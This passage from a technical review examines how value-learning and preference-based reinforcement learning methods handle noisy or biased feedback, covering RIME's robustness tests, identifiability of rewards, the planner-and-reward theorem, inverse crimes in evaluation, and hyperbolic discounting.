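Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on errors that are more likely for some pairs of clips than for others. They define noise by a function N that gives, for every pair, the probability that the teacher answers wrongly. With random flips, N is the same for every pair. In their other teachers, N depends on how similar the clips are, how forcefully the robot moves, or how sure the reward model is. They matched the overall error rate, so any difference in the score comes from which answers are wrong and not from how many. The scores below are for RIME when 30% of the answers are wrong:

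| Noise | Where the errors fall | Walker | Half-Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | anywhere, at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Magnitude | clips with very different joint torques | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Distance | clips that resemble each other | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Uncertainty | clips to which the reward model gives nearly equal scores | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Adversarial | pairs where the wrong answer seems most plausible to the reward model | 550 | 408 | 85 |
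| Distance hybrid | a mix of distance and uncertainty | 369 | 295 | 156 |
| Magnitude hybrid | a mix of magnitude and uncertainty | 338 | 403 | 130 |

Two other noise types measure the similarity of clips using a neural network's compressed descriptions of them. Across all eight noise types, three robots and four error rates, RIME scored lower than it did with uniform noise in 65 of 96 comparisons. It scored lower in 30 of 32 comparisons on Half-Cheetah, but in only 11 of 32 on Walker.

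Errors about similar clips did relatively little harm in some tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because similar clips tend to have similar rewards, so a wrong answer matters little. Errors on pairs where the reward model is uncertain were often worse. At an error rate of 40%, these errors reduced RIME's score on Half-Cheetah from 309 to 2. The algorithms mainly select pairs for which several copies of the reward model make conflicting predictions, since the teacher's answers about those pairs are the most informative. Wrong answers about those pairs therefore have the most influence on learning. RIME's filter helps little, because a reward model that is uncertain which clip is better gives neither answer a low probability.

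The magnitude hybrid lowered the score on all three robots at every error rate. But Li and colleagues tried several mixtures of magnitude and uncertainty and reported the "optimum" for each robot and error rate, so some of this consistency may come from choosing the mixture this way.

The newer experiments also did not reproduce RIME's original score on Walker. With 30% of answers flipped at random, RIME scored 741 on Walker in its original paper and 363 here, apparently with the same number of answers. Its Quadruped scores were close, at 301 originally and 313 here. PEBBLE, which has no filter, scored 535 on Walker in the newer experiments, so RIME did worse than PEBBLE there even with the noise it was designed for. RIME's failures on Walker may therefore be due as much to the new runs as to the new types of noise.

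Li and colleagues also compared RIME with PEBBLE and two other algorithms that have no filter. RIME did not come first in 94% of cases on Half-Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. SURF, which uses its own reward model to label extra pairs, was often the worst, probably because it multiplied the teacher's errors. RIME was the only algorithm they tested that filters the teacher's answers, so their results are evidence against one way of removing noise, and other ways might do better.

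They then replaced the programmed teacher with Qwen 2.5 VL models, which can interpret images. In one task, the model looked at two pictures of a pole balanced on a cart and said which pole was closer to upright. The smallest model got 46% of its answers wrong, but an agent trained on its answers scored −201, where 0 would be nearly perfect. An agent trained with the same share of answers flipped at random scored −2,237. Most of the model's errors were on pairs where the poles were at almost the same angle, so it hardly mattered which picture was better. The reverse was true for a larger model, which got 7% wrong. Its agent scored −158, and the one trained with random flips scored −22. The larger models had only one run each, so these differences could be due to chance.

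Some errors in a second task, in which a robot arm had to push a football into a goal, looked more like the night-time teacher's. In one picture the ball was already in the goal, but the model answered that the ball was out of view. If the model regularly misses balls that are partly hidden by the goal, it will undervalue successful outcomes.

### When people answer the questions

The error rate alone is a poor guide to how well a method will learn, and this holds for human answers too. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people were at best as efficient as the synthetic teacher on most of the simulated robots, but they did clearly better on a four-legged robot called Ant. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which helped Ant learn faster than it did from the planted reward, even though that reward also included a bonus for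 staying upright.

The same researchers tried seven Atari games, with 5,500 human answers for each. On most of them, training on human answers worked about as well as training on the synthetic teacher's answers or slightly worse, and often matched training on 40% fewer synthetic answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons for the shortfall: people made mistakes, different contractors disagreed about the same run, and contractors worked at uneven speeds, so that too many answers covered the same stage of training. The constructed noise described so far imitates only the mistakes, because a single simulated teacher that answers instantly can't reproduce the disagreement or the uneven pace.

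In Q\*bert, the agent performed almost as well as ordinary reinforcement learning when it learned from synthetic answers, but with human answers it never got past the first level. Short clips of this game can confuse people, whereas the synthetic teacher read the score directly. A person who can't follow a clip may guess, or may judge it by something easier to see. In either case, a test that used only perfect answers would have led researchers to expect success.

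In Enduro, a racing game, the human answers were better than the synthetic ones. The game rewards a player for passing other cars, which an agent that drives at random rarely does. People tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, so the agent had something to learn from before it ever passed one. Measured against the game's own reward, some of these answers would count as systematic errors, but they happened to steer the agent towards passing cars.

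Ibarz and colleagues used a synthetic teacher for most of their Atari experiments and hired contractors for the rest. They told the contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. This should discourage contractors from rewarding mere progress, but it doesn't help those who misunderstand the game. Poor results can also have causes other than the teacher's errors. In Private Eye, agents first learned by imitating an expert player, and further training on perfectly accurate synthetic comparisons made them much worse. If the researchers had used only human answers there, they might have attributed the decline to human error.

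Cheng and colleagues measured most directly how often people disagree with a planted reward. Five students with no background in robotics compared clips of a one-legged robot, knowing only that it should learn to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the same task. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row from 100 of these answers, while PEBBLE did much worse.

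This is hard to explain if the disagreements were random flips. An answer that is wrong at random 40% of the time carries about 0.03 bits of information about the right answer, so 100 of them carry about 3 bits. (By the same measure, the 40% shortfall in the Atari games corresponds to a flip rate of only about 8%.) Three bits seems far too little to teach a robot to do backflips, even if it had already learned something from its own exploration. More likely, many of the disagreements were over pairs of clips that were about equally bad, or the students were looking for something slightly different from what the experts had written down. Cheng and colleagues don't break the disagreements down by type, but they say the gap between simulated and human noise needs more study.

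### Fitting the noise to the person

Researchers can make a simulated teacher more realistic by measuring how noisy people are instead of assuming it. Lee and colleagues tested algorithms that assume the Boltzmann rule but are not given the teacher's β or biases, and they suggest that estimating these could improve learning.

If a method uses only one kind of answer, a wrong β does limited damage. If the method assumes β = 1 but the person's β is 0.5, the person makes more errors than the method predicts, so the method estimates every gap in value between options at half its true size. The order of the options and the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same.

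The damage can be greater when a method combines different kinds of evidence. Suppose someone values A at 3, B at 2 and C at 0, and is careful when comparing clips (β = 2) but clumsy when demonstrating a task (β = 0.5). The method learns about A and B from comparisons, where the log-odds are 2 × 1 = 2, and about B and C from demonstrations, where the log-odds are 0.5 × 2 = 1. If it assumes β = 1 for both, it infers values of 3 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. It would then give up B for an even chance of A or C, which has an expected value of 1.5 under these estimates. The person also values that gamble at 1.5 but would refuse it, because they value B at 2. This person has no bias, and more data would not change the result.

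Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, address this problem by fitting β to data separately for each type of feedback. The researcher offers people choices between options of known value and divides the log-odds of their answers by the gap in value. This requires the researcher to assign the values or teach them to the participants, and people may be more or less careful when pursuing their own goals. A single β per type also can't represent someone who is reliable on most questions and always wrong about the rest.

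### Judging something other than the sum of rewards

All the simulated teachers in the benchmark of Lee and colleagues add up the rewards in a clip, even if some of them weight the rewards unevenly or answer carelessly. Knox and colleagues tested whether people do this or judge a clip by its regret, which in a simple world without chance events is

regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end))

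where V is the state-value function of an agent that acts as well as possible.

In the delivery game, a van 10 moves from its destination is in a position worth 41 (nine moves at −1, then 50). In one clip the van drives three moves towards the destination, and in another it drives three moves away. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so a teacher that adds up rewards rates them equally. The first clip ends in a position worth 44, so its regret is 41 − (−3 + 44) = 0. The second ends in a position worth 38, so its regret is 41 − (−3 + 38) = 6. A teacher that judges by regret prefers the first clip, as most people probably would.

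The two theories can also contradict each other. Suppose a third van starts right next to its destination, moves away, comes back and arrives. Its rewards add up to 48, but it wasted two moves, so its regret is 2. This clip is 51 points better by total reward than the one in which the van drives three moves towards a distant destination, but slightly worse by regret. It's less obvious which clip people would prefer here, since arriving is the whole purpose of the game.

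Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted their 50 participants' choices better than the sum of rewards did. The participants knew the reward for each move. A researcher who scored their choices by total reward would have counted some choices as mistakes, and would have found the same mistakes with new participants.

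## What behaviour alone cannot reveal about values

Knox and colleagues could tell which theory fitted their participants' choices because they had taught the participants the rewards. If nobody knows the rewards, a puzzling choice may be a mistake or a sensible choice by someone who wants something else. Values are *identifiable* from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of it would rule out all but one answer. Researchers know what a simulated agent values, but those values may still not be identifiable from its behaviour.

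### Doubled values and halved rationality

The agent in the first worked example has β = 1 and values of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. A second agent with double those values (4, 2 and 0) and half the β (0.5) would make every choice with the same probabilities, because the Boltzmann rule uses only the product of β and the difference in value. For A and B, that product is 1 × 1 = 1 for the first agent and 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the second. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity for players of unknown rationality in competitive games.

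This is often as harmless as assuming the wrong β, but it matters when someone has to weigh one person's wishes against another's. Two flatmates may show the same pattern of choices about the heating even though one cares twice as much and chooses half as carefully. In a test, a method that is given the planted β can recover the true strengths of their preferences, but the researcher supplied that information.

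Reversing the signs of both β and the values also leaves the agent's choices unchanged. An agent with β = −1 favours whatever it values less, so with values of −2, −1 and 0 it makes the same choices as the original agent. Researchers exclude this agent by requiring β to be positive, which is a sensible assumption but not one that the choices themselves justify.

### Reward shaping

Researchers often give a learning agent extra rewards, for instance for getting closer to a goal, so that it learns faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this without changing which behaviour is best. The researcher assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state and replaces the reward R with

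R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. Along a complete route, all the potentials cancel except the one at the start, which is the same for every route from there.

In the delivery game, let the potential of each square be its state value: 48 at three moves from the destination, 49 at two, 50 at one, and 0 at the destination itself. Three moves away, a move in the right direction now scores −1 + 49 − 48 = 0, and a move in the wrong direction scores −1 + 47 − 48 = −2. The final move, which used to gain 50, scores 50 + 0 − 50 = 0. Arriving is now worth nothing, and the van only loses points for wasted moves, but the best routes are exactly what they were. (The new rewards are the regrets from the previous section with a minus sign.)

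Watching the van learn might not help either. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping rewards affect some common learning algorithms in the same way as changing their starting estimates of how good each action is. For a broad class of learners, an observer could not distinguish an agent rewarded for approaching the destination from one that started with optimistic estimates of the value of being near it.

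Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the rewards, apart from shaping and multiplying them all by a positive number, can alter the best behaviour in some environment. But within a single environment, many more changes leave the best behaviour the same. For example, a perfect driver would take the same routes if the penalty for a wasted move were 200 instead of 2. A Boltzmann driver would waste fewer moves at the higher penalty, so its behaviour would reveal the change.

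Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the complete behaviour of a Boltzmann agent with a known β determines its rewards except for exactly two kinds of change, which are shaping and moving reward between the chance outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, if a road is jammed half the time, a driver who loses 10 in a jam and nothing otherwise behaves like one who loses 5 either way.

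Rewards that only record an agent's habits can reproduce its behaviour exactly. Suppose that a driver turns left at a junction 70% of the time and right 30%. Set the reward for turning left to ln 0.7, about −0.36, and the reward for turning right to ln 0.3, about −1.20, and set the rewards at every other junction in the same way. An agent with β = 1 that chooses by the Boltzmann rule, and expects to keep doing so, will then drive exactly as the driver does. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the proof. Rawat and Rust show that these rewards differ from the driver's true rewards only by a shaping term.

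The difference appears when the world changes. Perhaps the real driver turned left because that road was faster. If a landslide then made it very slow, the driver would start turning right. The rewards based on habit would still predict a left turn 70% of the time, whatever happened to the roads.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity is a property of the choice model, so a better estimator cannot remove it. With 10 junctions and three possible actions at each, the reward function has 30 numbers, but complete knowledge of the behaviour supplies only 20 independent ones, since the third probability at each junction follows from the other two. Rawat and Rust explain that economists often supply the missing ten by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. If that assumption is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly,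 but its rewards are wrong and its predictions about a changed world may be wrong too. Observing the agent in a second environment, where actions have sufficiently different effects, can also determine the rewards up to a constant.

Comparisons reveal more in some respects. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited answers from a Boltzmann teacher with a known β determine the reward of every possible move, provided the teacher judges clips by their total reward and the clips can be any length, including single moves and empty clips. If the teacher compares only complete routes from the usual starting points, some forms of shaping again cannot be detected.

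### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent gets from its values to its choices. Mindermann and Armstrong drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and slips. If π is the person's policy, then a planner and a reward are compatible with it when

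p(R) = π.

Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows π completely, so further observation has nothing to add.

Any behaviour is compatible with *every* reward function. For example, a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy π would produce the same behaviour under any reward function. This planner is obviously not a realistic model of human psychology, but the behaviour alone cannot rule it out.

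Consider a man who sets an alarm for six every evening, puts out his running shoes, and turns the alarm off every morning to sleep until eight. Here are five ways to describe him, with what each implies for someone who wants to help:

| Planner | Reward | How to help |
|---|---|---|
| Gives too much weight to comfort when half asleep | 10 for a run, 4 for more sleep | Get him out of bed |
| Fully rational | 1 for each thing he actually does, 0 for anything else | Leave him alone |
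| Fully anti-rational, always picks the worst action | −1 for each thing he actually does, 0 for anything else | Stop him from doing any of it |
| Indifferent, acts the same whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing makes any difference |
| The first planner reversed | −10 for a run, −4 for more sleep | Keep him in bed |

The reversed planner treats any reward function as the first planner would treat its negative, so pairing it with the negated reward produces the original behaviour. Each of the five descriptions covers every situation, so they all predict the same behaviour, even on holiday or after a move to another city. Observing a second environment therefore can't distinguish them, although it can help with shaping.

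Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem to show how much an AI system could lose if it knows nothing about the planner. Whatever the system does, there is a reward function consistent with the man's behaviour under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

The second description in the table looks like cheating because it rewards the man for whatever he does. Scientists normally reject such explanations by preferring simpler ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by their combined *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces both.

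Suppose the shortest program for the man's complete behaviour is 1,000 bits long. Running a compatible planner on its reward produces that behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than 1,000 bits. But a few extra instructions turn the program into one of the unwanted pairs, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever this program does, then choose the highest reward" or "ignore the reward and do what this program does". If the extra instructions take 20 bits, these pairs need about 1,020 bits, close to the minimum. Reversing the first description takes only two minus signs, so simplicity barely distinguishes the man who wants to run from the man who doesn't.

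This part of the argument is a proof, but the argument also requires the intended pair to be longer than the unwanted ones, which Mindermann and Armstrong only conjecture. A standard preference for simplicity halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, so if the intended pair needed only 1,000 bits, it would be about a million times as probable as an unwanted pair that needed 1,020.

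The paper gives fairly good reasons to think that the intended pair is more complex than the unwanted ones. The intended pair has to contain both the behaviour and a judgement about how far each choice was a mistake. The paper cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, apparently with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. A full description of these people would have to say how much of each offer was error. People also disagree about such judgements, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. If the judgements took 200 extra bits, simplicity would strongly favour the unwanted pairs.

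The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the intended pair has the code "0". Mindermann and Armstrong assume a language in which basic operations, such as choosing the largest number or adding a minus sign, have short codes. They acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, because that planner runs as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the standard unwanted pairs, but one could get around this by combining two of those pairs, using one in half of all situations and the other in the rest.

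### Labels that only the researcher can see

*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent with a very short program. The agent presses button 0 until an outsider presses button X, then switches to button 1. Each further press of X makes it switch again. The agent might value pressing button 0, with X interfering. It might value pressing button 1, with X freeing it to do so. Or it might always do what it wants, with X changing what it wants. Even knowing the whole program, we can't tell which description is right. A researcher could choose any of the three as the correct answer without changing the agent's behaviour.

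Something similar happens in a larger toy model, by Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. A recommender system picks one of 1,000 videos a day for a simulated user. Five numbers describe what the user enjoys, such as genre and storyline, and five describe the user's weakness for tricks such as cliff-hangers. Each video has ten matching numbers. The probability that the user watches a video to the end is

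exp(−D_R² − D_p²)

where D_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and D_p is the distance between the video and the user's weaknesses. The user's benefit from watching is 10 − 100·D_R², so the weaknesses don't count.

Suppose one video has D_R² = 0.05 and D_p² = 0.40, and another has the two values reversed. The user has a 64% chance of finishing each one, but the first is worth +5 to the user and the second −30. If Gorman and Armstrong had swapped the labels "preference" and "irrationality", the user would have watched the same videos, but the first would have been worth −30 and the second +5. The labels greatly affect the results. A system that knew everything about the user and maximised complete views got 77% of its videos watched, with an average value to the user of −2.4. One that chose by the preferences alone got 46% watched, with an average value of about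 +3.

The researcher in such a test knows which numbers are values, and this knowledge can easily get into the method. The researcher might, for example, let the learned reward depend only on the five preference features, or adjust the method until its output looks right. Gorman and Armstrong warn that programmers who correct "obvious" errors or label data in "obvious" ways can add assumptions about values without noticing.

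A simple way to check whether a method relies on behaviour alone is to run it on two simulated agents that behave identically but are labelled with opposite values. If it uses only behaviour, it must return the same estimate for both agents, so it will be wrong about at least one. If it gets both right, it must have used other information.

Toy agents may also make simplicity look more useful than it is. A researcher usually writes a simulated agent as a short planner and a short list of values, and this program may well be the shortest description of the agent's behaviour. The conjecture that the intended pair is longer would then fail for that agent. A method that prefers simple explanations could therefore succeed with the agent, apart from the problem of minus signs, but still fail with people, because nobody wrote their behaviour in this form.

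### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Mindermann and Armstrong respond by adding *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational. One weak assumption is that people usually do better by their own values than they would by acting at random. This excludes the fully anti-rational description of the man with the alarm. It also counts against the reversed description if, in the rest of his life, he mostly gets what the first description says he wants. But the fully rational description easily satisfies this assumption.

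To conclude that he really wants to run, we need a stronger assumption, such as that plans made when wide awake count for more than choices made half asleep. Many people would accept that here, but it would be less convincing if he had set the alarm only because a friend made him feel guilty. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list of such assumptions would be too complex to write by hand, and expect developers to find them by trial and error.

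Researchers can use a toy test to check whether a method draws the right conclusions from an assumption, and to measure how much worse the method does when the simulated agent violates that assumption. But the test can't show that the assumption is true of people, because the researchers decide whether the simulated agent satisfies it.

People constantly work out what others want, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this is consistent with the theorem, which applies to human observers too, because people must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Asking many people whether the man made a mistake could therefore be a practical source of normative assumptions. This agreement has limits, however. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a study in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and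 another in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values.

Simulated judges can't test this approach, because they would agree with each other only if the researcher programmed them to. Human judges could examine a simulated agent, but they would need to see more than its choices. In the video example, they would recognise a weakness from the word "cliff-hangers". If they saw ten unnamed features, they would have no basis for a judgement. Such a test could usefully show how far people agree with the researcher's labels, but the labels would still be the researcher's opinion.

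### Evidence about how the agent decides

Looking inside an agent can provide evidence about its values that its actions don't. Mindermann and Armstrong imagine Alice playing the last round of a poker hand against Bob. She holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which is consistent with two goals that are opposites in this situation. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds that Bob doesn't have the tens, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he does.

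We can distinguish the two cases by looking at Alice's decision procedure. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is *below* 50%. This works only if the variables inside her mean what they appear to mean. The variables in the printed procedure have helpful names, which those in a brain lack.

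A toy test can check this approach if the researcher removes the names of the agent's internal quantities and lets the method work out which one represents the chance of winning. Reading values from inside a trained network is a harder version of the same task. Looking inside the agent may not be enough, because an agent like the one with the buttons has no estimates or goals in its program to find.

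The theorem also applies to what people say about their own wishes, although such statements are useful. If the man with the alarm says at breakfast that he wishes he had gone running, his remark is one more piece of behaviour. Treating it as evidence of his wishes requires assuming that he is sincere and knows what he wants.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Some apparent mistakes happen because people are wrong about the facts. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because this looked like a grasp. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating such feedback as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened.

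A list of features describes each clip. The clip's true value is the sum of each feature's real strength multiplied by how much the evaluator values that feature. The evaluator's feedback is based on the same values, but uses the strengths the evaluator believes the features have instead of their real strengths.

For example, suppose an evaluator values a grasp at 10 and each second of waiting at −1. In one clip, the hand hovers in front of the ball for two seconds, and the evaluator wrongly believes the hand has grasped the ball and gives feedback of 10 − 2 = 8. In a second clip, the evaluator correctly sees three seconds without a grasp and gives feedback of −3. A method that is given these beliefs can solve the two equations to recover the values of 10 and −1, then calculate that the first clip was worth −2. If the method instead treated the feedback as the true value of each clip, it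 would learn that hovering is worth 8.

The equations can have more than one solution. If the evaluator had seen only two-second clips and believed that all of them showed a grasp, values of 8 for a grasp and 0 for waiting would fit equally well. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs about the clips are varied enough to cover, in combination, every mixture of features that can occur.

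Their theory assumes that the method is given the features, the beliefs and the exact feedback. They admit that this is unrealistic and suggest that large pretrained AI models could supply an approximate model of the beliefs, but they report no experiments. If the beliefs are unknown, the feedback is ambiguous again, because it could also come from someone who sees perfectly well and likes hovering hands. Rawat and Rust describe a study that solved the reverse problem. The researchers assumed that professional tennis players value a won game at 1 and a lost one at 0, and used the players' serves to infer their beliefs about their chances.

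A toy test can check whether a method recovers planted values when it is given the planted beliefs, and how quickly its estimate gets worse when the beliefs it is given differ slightly from the planted ones. It can't show that real evaluators hold the beliefs the model assigns to them. Researchers can partly check this by asking evaluators after each clip whether the robot's hand was holding the ball. They can also tell which of these beliefs are false, because the simulator records where the ball was, but there is no similar record of how much the evaluators wanted the robot to grasp it.

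## Tests in which the simulator and the method share assumptions

A method that is told what an evaluator believes has part of the answer in advance. So does a method that assumes the Boltzmann rule when the researcher used that rule to generate the choices, though this is harder to notice. The method still has to find the values, but it already has the correct account of how values turn into choices, which it would not have with real people.

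### The inverse crime

Researchers in other sciences call this flaw an *inverse crime*. In an *inverse problem*, they work back from measurements to their cause, for instance from waves to the shape of the object that reflected them. Wirgin (2004), in *The inverse crime*, uses the term for producing synthetic data and then inverting them with the same model or very nearly the same one. The term comes from a textbook on wave scattering by Colton and Kress, who warned that such a test makes the inversion trivial. *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) warns that this kind of test can make a method's errors look smaller than they are.

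One of Wirgin's examples shows the kind of error that such a test hides. Suppose a quantity x produces the measurement x + 0.2x², but the method assumes the measurement is simply x. If the true x is 0.5, the method returns 0.55, which is 10% too high, and repeating the measurement doesn't reduce the error. If the simulator also left out the squared term, the method would return exactly 0.5, and the researcher would report an error of zero.

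Wirgin nevertheless argues that the crime can be useful. In another example, a wave bounces off a flat mirror, and the method has to find the mirror's position from one measurement of the reflection. Even with exactly the right model, it finds infinitely many evenly spaced positions that fit. A second measurement at another frequency singles out the correct one. This kind of ambiguity is easiest to detect when the model is right, because then a wrong model can't be the cause. Similarly, a test with a Boltzmann agent and a Boltzmann method could reveal the ambiguity between β and the size of the values.

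*EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a guide to imaging the inside of an object from electrical measurements, treats the two kinds of test as successive stages. Recovering noiseless data from the same model is a natural first check, and failure points to a fault in the program. The best practice after that is to generate the data with an independent model, or at least on a much finer grid of points.

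It is unclear how independent the second model has to be. *AdjointFlow* (2026) trains a wave-imaging method on data from one numerical solver and tests it on data from less accurate ones. This changes the simulated measurements by up to 10%, but the physics stays the same. In value learning, drawing new planted values or changing β would be a similarly modest change. A harder test would change the rule the agent uses to choose.

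### An agent that discounts in an unexpected way

Consider an agent that values a reward of size D after t steps at D/(1 + t). This is a form of *hyperbolic discounting*, which psychologists and economists use to describe human impatience. Value-learning methods usually assume *exponential* discounting, in which every step of delay multiplies the value by the same factor γ. The agent faces two offers:

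| Offer | Value of the 6 | Value of the 10 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 now, or 10 after one step | 6 | 10/2 = 5 | 6 |
| 6 after five steps, or 10 after six | 6/6 = 1 | 10/7 = 1.43 | 10 |

An exponential discounter takes the 6 in the first offer only if 6 is more than 10γ, so γ must be below 0.6. It takes the 10 in the second offer only if 10γ⁶ is more than 6γ⁵, so γ must be above 0.6. No fixed rate produces both choices. A method that assumes a fixed rate has to treat one of the choices as noise or explain it with a value the agent doesn't have. With γ = 0.9, for example, the agent would choose the 6 in the first offer only if it placed a bonus of more than 3 on getting something immediately.

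Suppose the agent also makes Boltzmann errors with β = 1. It takes the 6 in the first offer 73% of the time and the 10 in the second offer 61% of the time. A method that is given β and the reward sizes, and estimates only γ, would estimate γ as 0.5 from the first offer alone and about 0.76 from the second alone. If it is fitted to equal numbers of choices from the two offers, the best estimate is 0.5, and it predicts that the agent will take the 10 in the second offer only 49% of the time.

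More data would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise. An assistant that relied on this estimate would value a reward of 10 after six steps at 0.16, whereas the agent values it at 1.43, so the assistant would neglect the agent's long-term interests. Yet the same method would have recovered γ correctly from a simulated agent that discounted exponentially.

### Three checks from cognitive science

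Psychologists also fit models of choice to behaviour. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) separates three checks that a single recovery test can conflate.

*Parameter recovery* is a deliberate inverse crime. The researcher simulates choices from a model with known parameters, fits the same model to those choices and compares the fitted parameters with the known ones. Wilson and Collins simulate 1,000 players, each choosing 1,000 times between two slot machines that pay out 20% and 80% of the time. The method recovers β best when it lies between 1 and 10. When β is large enough, players with different values behave almost identically, so the researcher can't infer β accurately from their choices. Wilson and Collins recommend testing the range of parameters found in real participants. They also call successful recovery a best-case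 scenario, because the mind is probably much more complicated than any model of it.

*Model recovery* checks whether the data can show which model produced them. The researcher simulates choices from each of several models, fits all the models to every dataset and counts how often the right one is picked. Wilson and Collins compare five models in a noisy version of the slot-machine task. The most complicated model is picked for only 30% of its own datasets, while a model of players who press buttons at random is picked for all of its own. But the random model is also picked for many datasets from the other models. If the five models are equally likely to begin with, a new dataset for which the random model is picked has only a 54% chance of having come from it. For the most complicated model, the chance is 97%.

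In the discounting example, the first offer could never distinguish the two kinds of discounting, because the hyperbolic agent and an exponential agent with γ = 0.5 both take the 6 in 73% of choices. On the second offer, the hyperbolic agent takes the 10 in 61% of choices and the exponential agent does so in 49%, so a few hundred choices would be enough to tell them apart. A researcher who ran this check before collecting data from people would learn that the experiment has to include the distant offer.

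A recent study of anxiety, *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, reports both model recovery and parameter recovery. Model comparison selected the correct model for 104 of the 120 datasets simulated from one model and 101 of the 120 simulated from the other. The correlations between true and recovered parameters were above 0.9 for one model and 0.75 for the other, which has a single parameter. These are good results, but they apply only to participants who follow one of the two models.

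For the third check, *validation*, Wilson and Collins recommend running the fitted model as a simulated participant and looking for the patterns that the real participants showed. They describe a case in which a model that only repeats earlier choices fitted the data better than one that responds to wins and losses. The repeating model fitted well because choices tend to repeat, but it ignores rewards, so it could not switch when the better option became the worse one.

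Wilson and Collins also show that a small omission from a model can make its other estimates worse. They simulate players who slightly favour the machine on the left, then fit a model without this habit. The estimates of β and of the players' learning speed become much worse, and adding one parameter for the habit corrects them. A researcher who wants to know what people value may therefore have to model habits unrelated to their values.

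For value learning, even the third check can miss errors. By the planner-and-reward theorem in the previous section, a wrong account of someone's values can predict their behaviour perfectly if it is paired with a matching account of their mistakes.

### Temptation and false beliefs

Someone who already suspects a particular bias can build it into the method. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs. Its agents walk around a small grid to find somewhere to eat.

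Suppose the two offers above are a doughnut worth 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café worth 10, and the route to the café passes the doughnut shop one step before the end. Five steps from the shop, the agent prefers the café, so it sets off. At the shop door, it prefers the doughnut and goes in. Evans and colleagues call this agent *Naive* because it does not foresee its own change of mind. A *Sophisticated* agent does foresee it and takes a detour around the shop. If the detour takes eight steps to reach the café, the meal is worth 10/9 = 1.11 at the start, still more than the doughnut.

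The method considers many possible agents, which differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience, noise and type, and calculates how probable each one is given the route. Several explanations may fit the same route. If a noodle shop on the detour is closed, for instance, the agent may have been avoiding temptation, or it may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

In one demonstration, an agent goes to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once. The method, which allows for inconsistent discounting, gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café. Without inconsistent discounting, the method infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and must treat one of the three walks as noise. The 59% depends partly on an assumption about noise, and rises if the method starts with a lower probability that the agent is very noisy.

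Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw an agent that had earlier shown a preference for the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent yielded to temptation or avoided it. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations, without knowing the agent's tastes or whether it knew which shops were open. The three most likely kinds of explanation were the same for the people and the method, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation for both.

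In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% concluded that the agent preferred the café. This is close to the method's 59%, but the reported margin of error is 7 points, so the people may have been evenly split. The figures also measure different things, since 54% is the share of people who gave that answer and 59% is the method's confidence in it.

Human judges provide a check that does not depend on the method's equations, whereas a simulated agent built on those equations would not. But the judges can still make the same mistakes as the method, and in this case there was no real diner whose preferences could be used to check the answers. Evans and colleagues ask for alternatives to human judgement as the standard.

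### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

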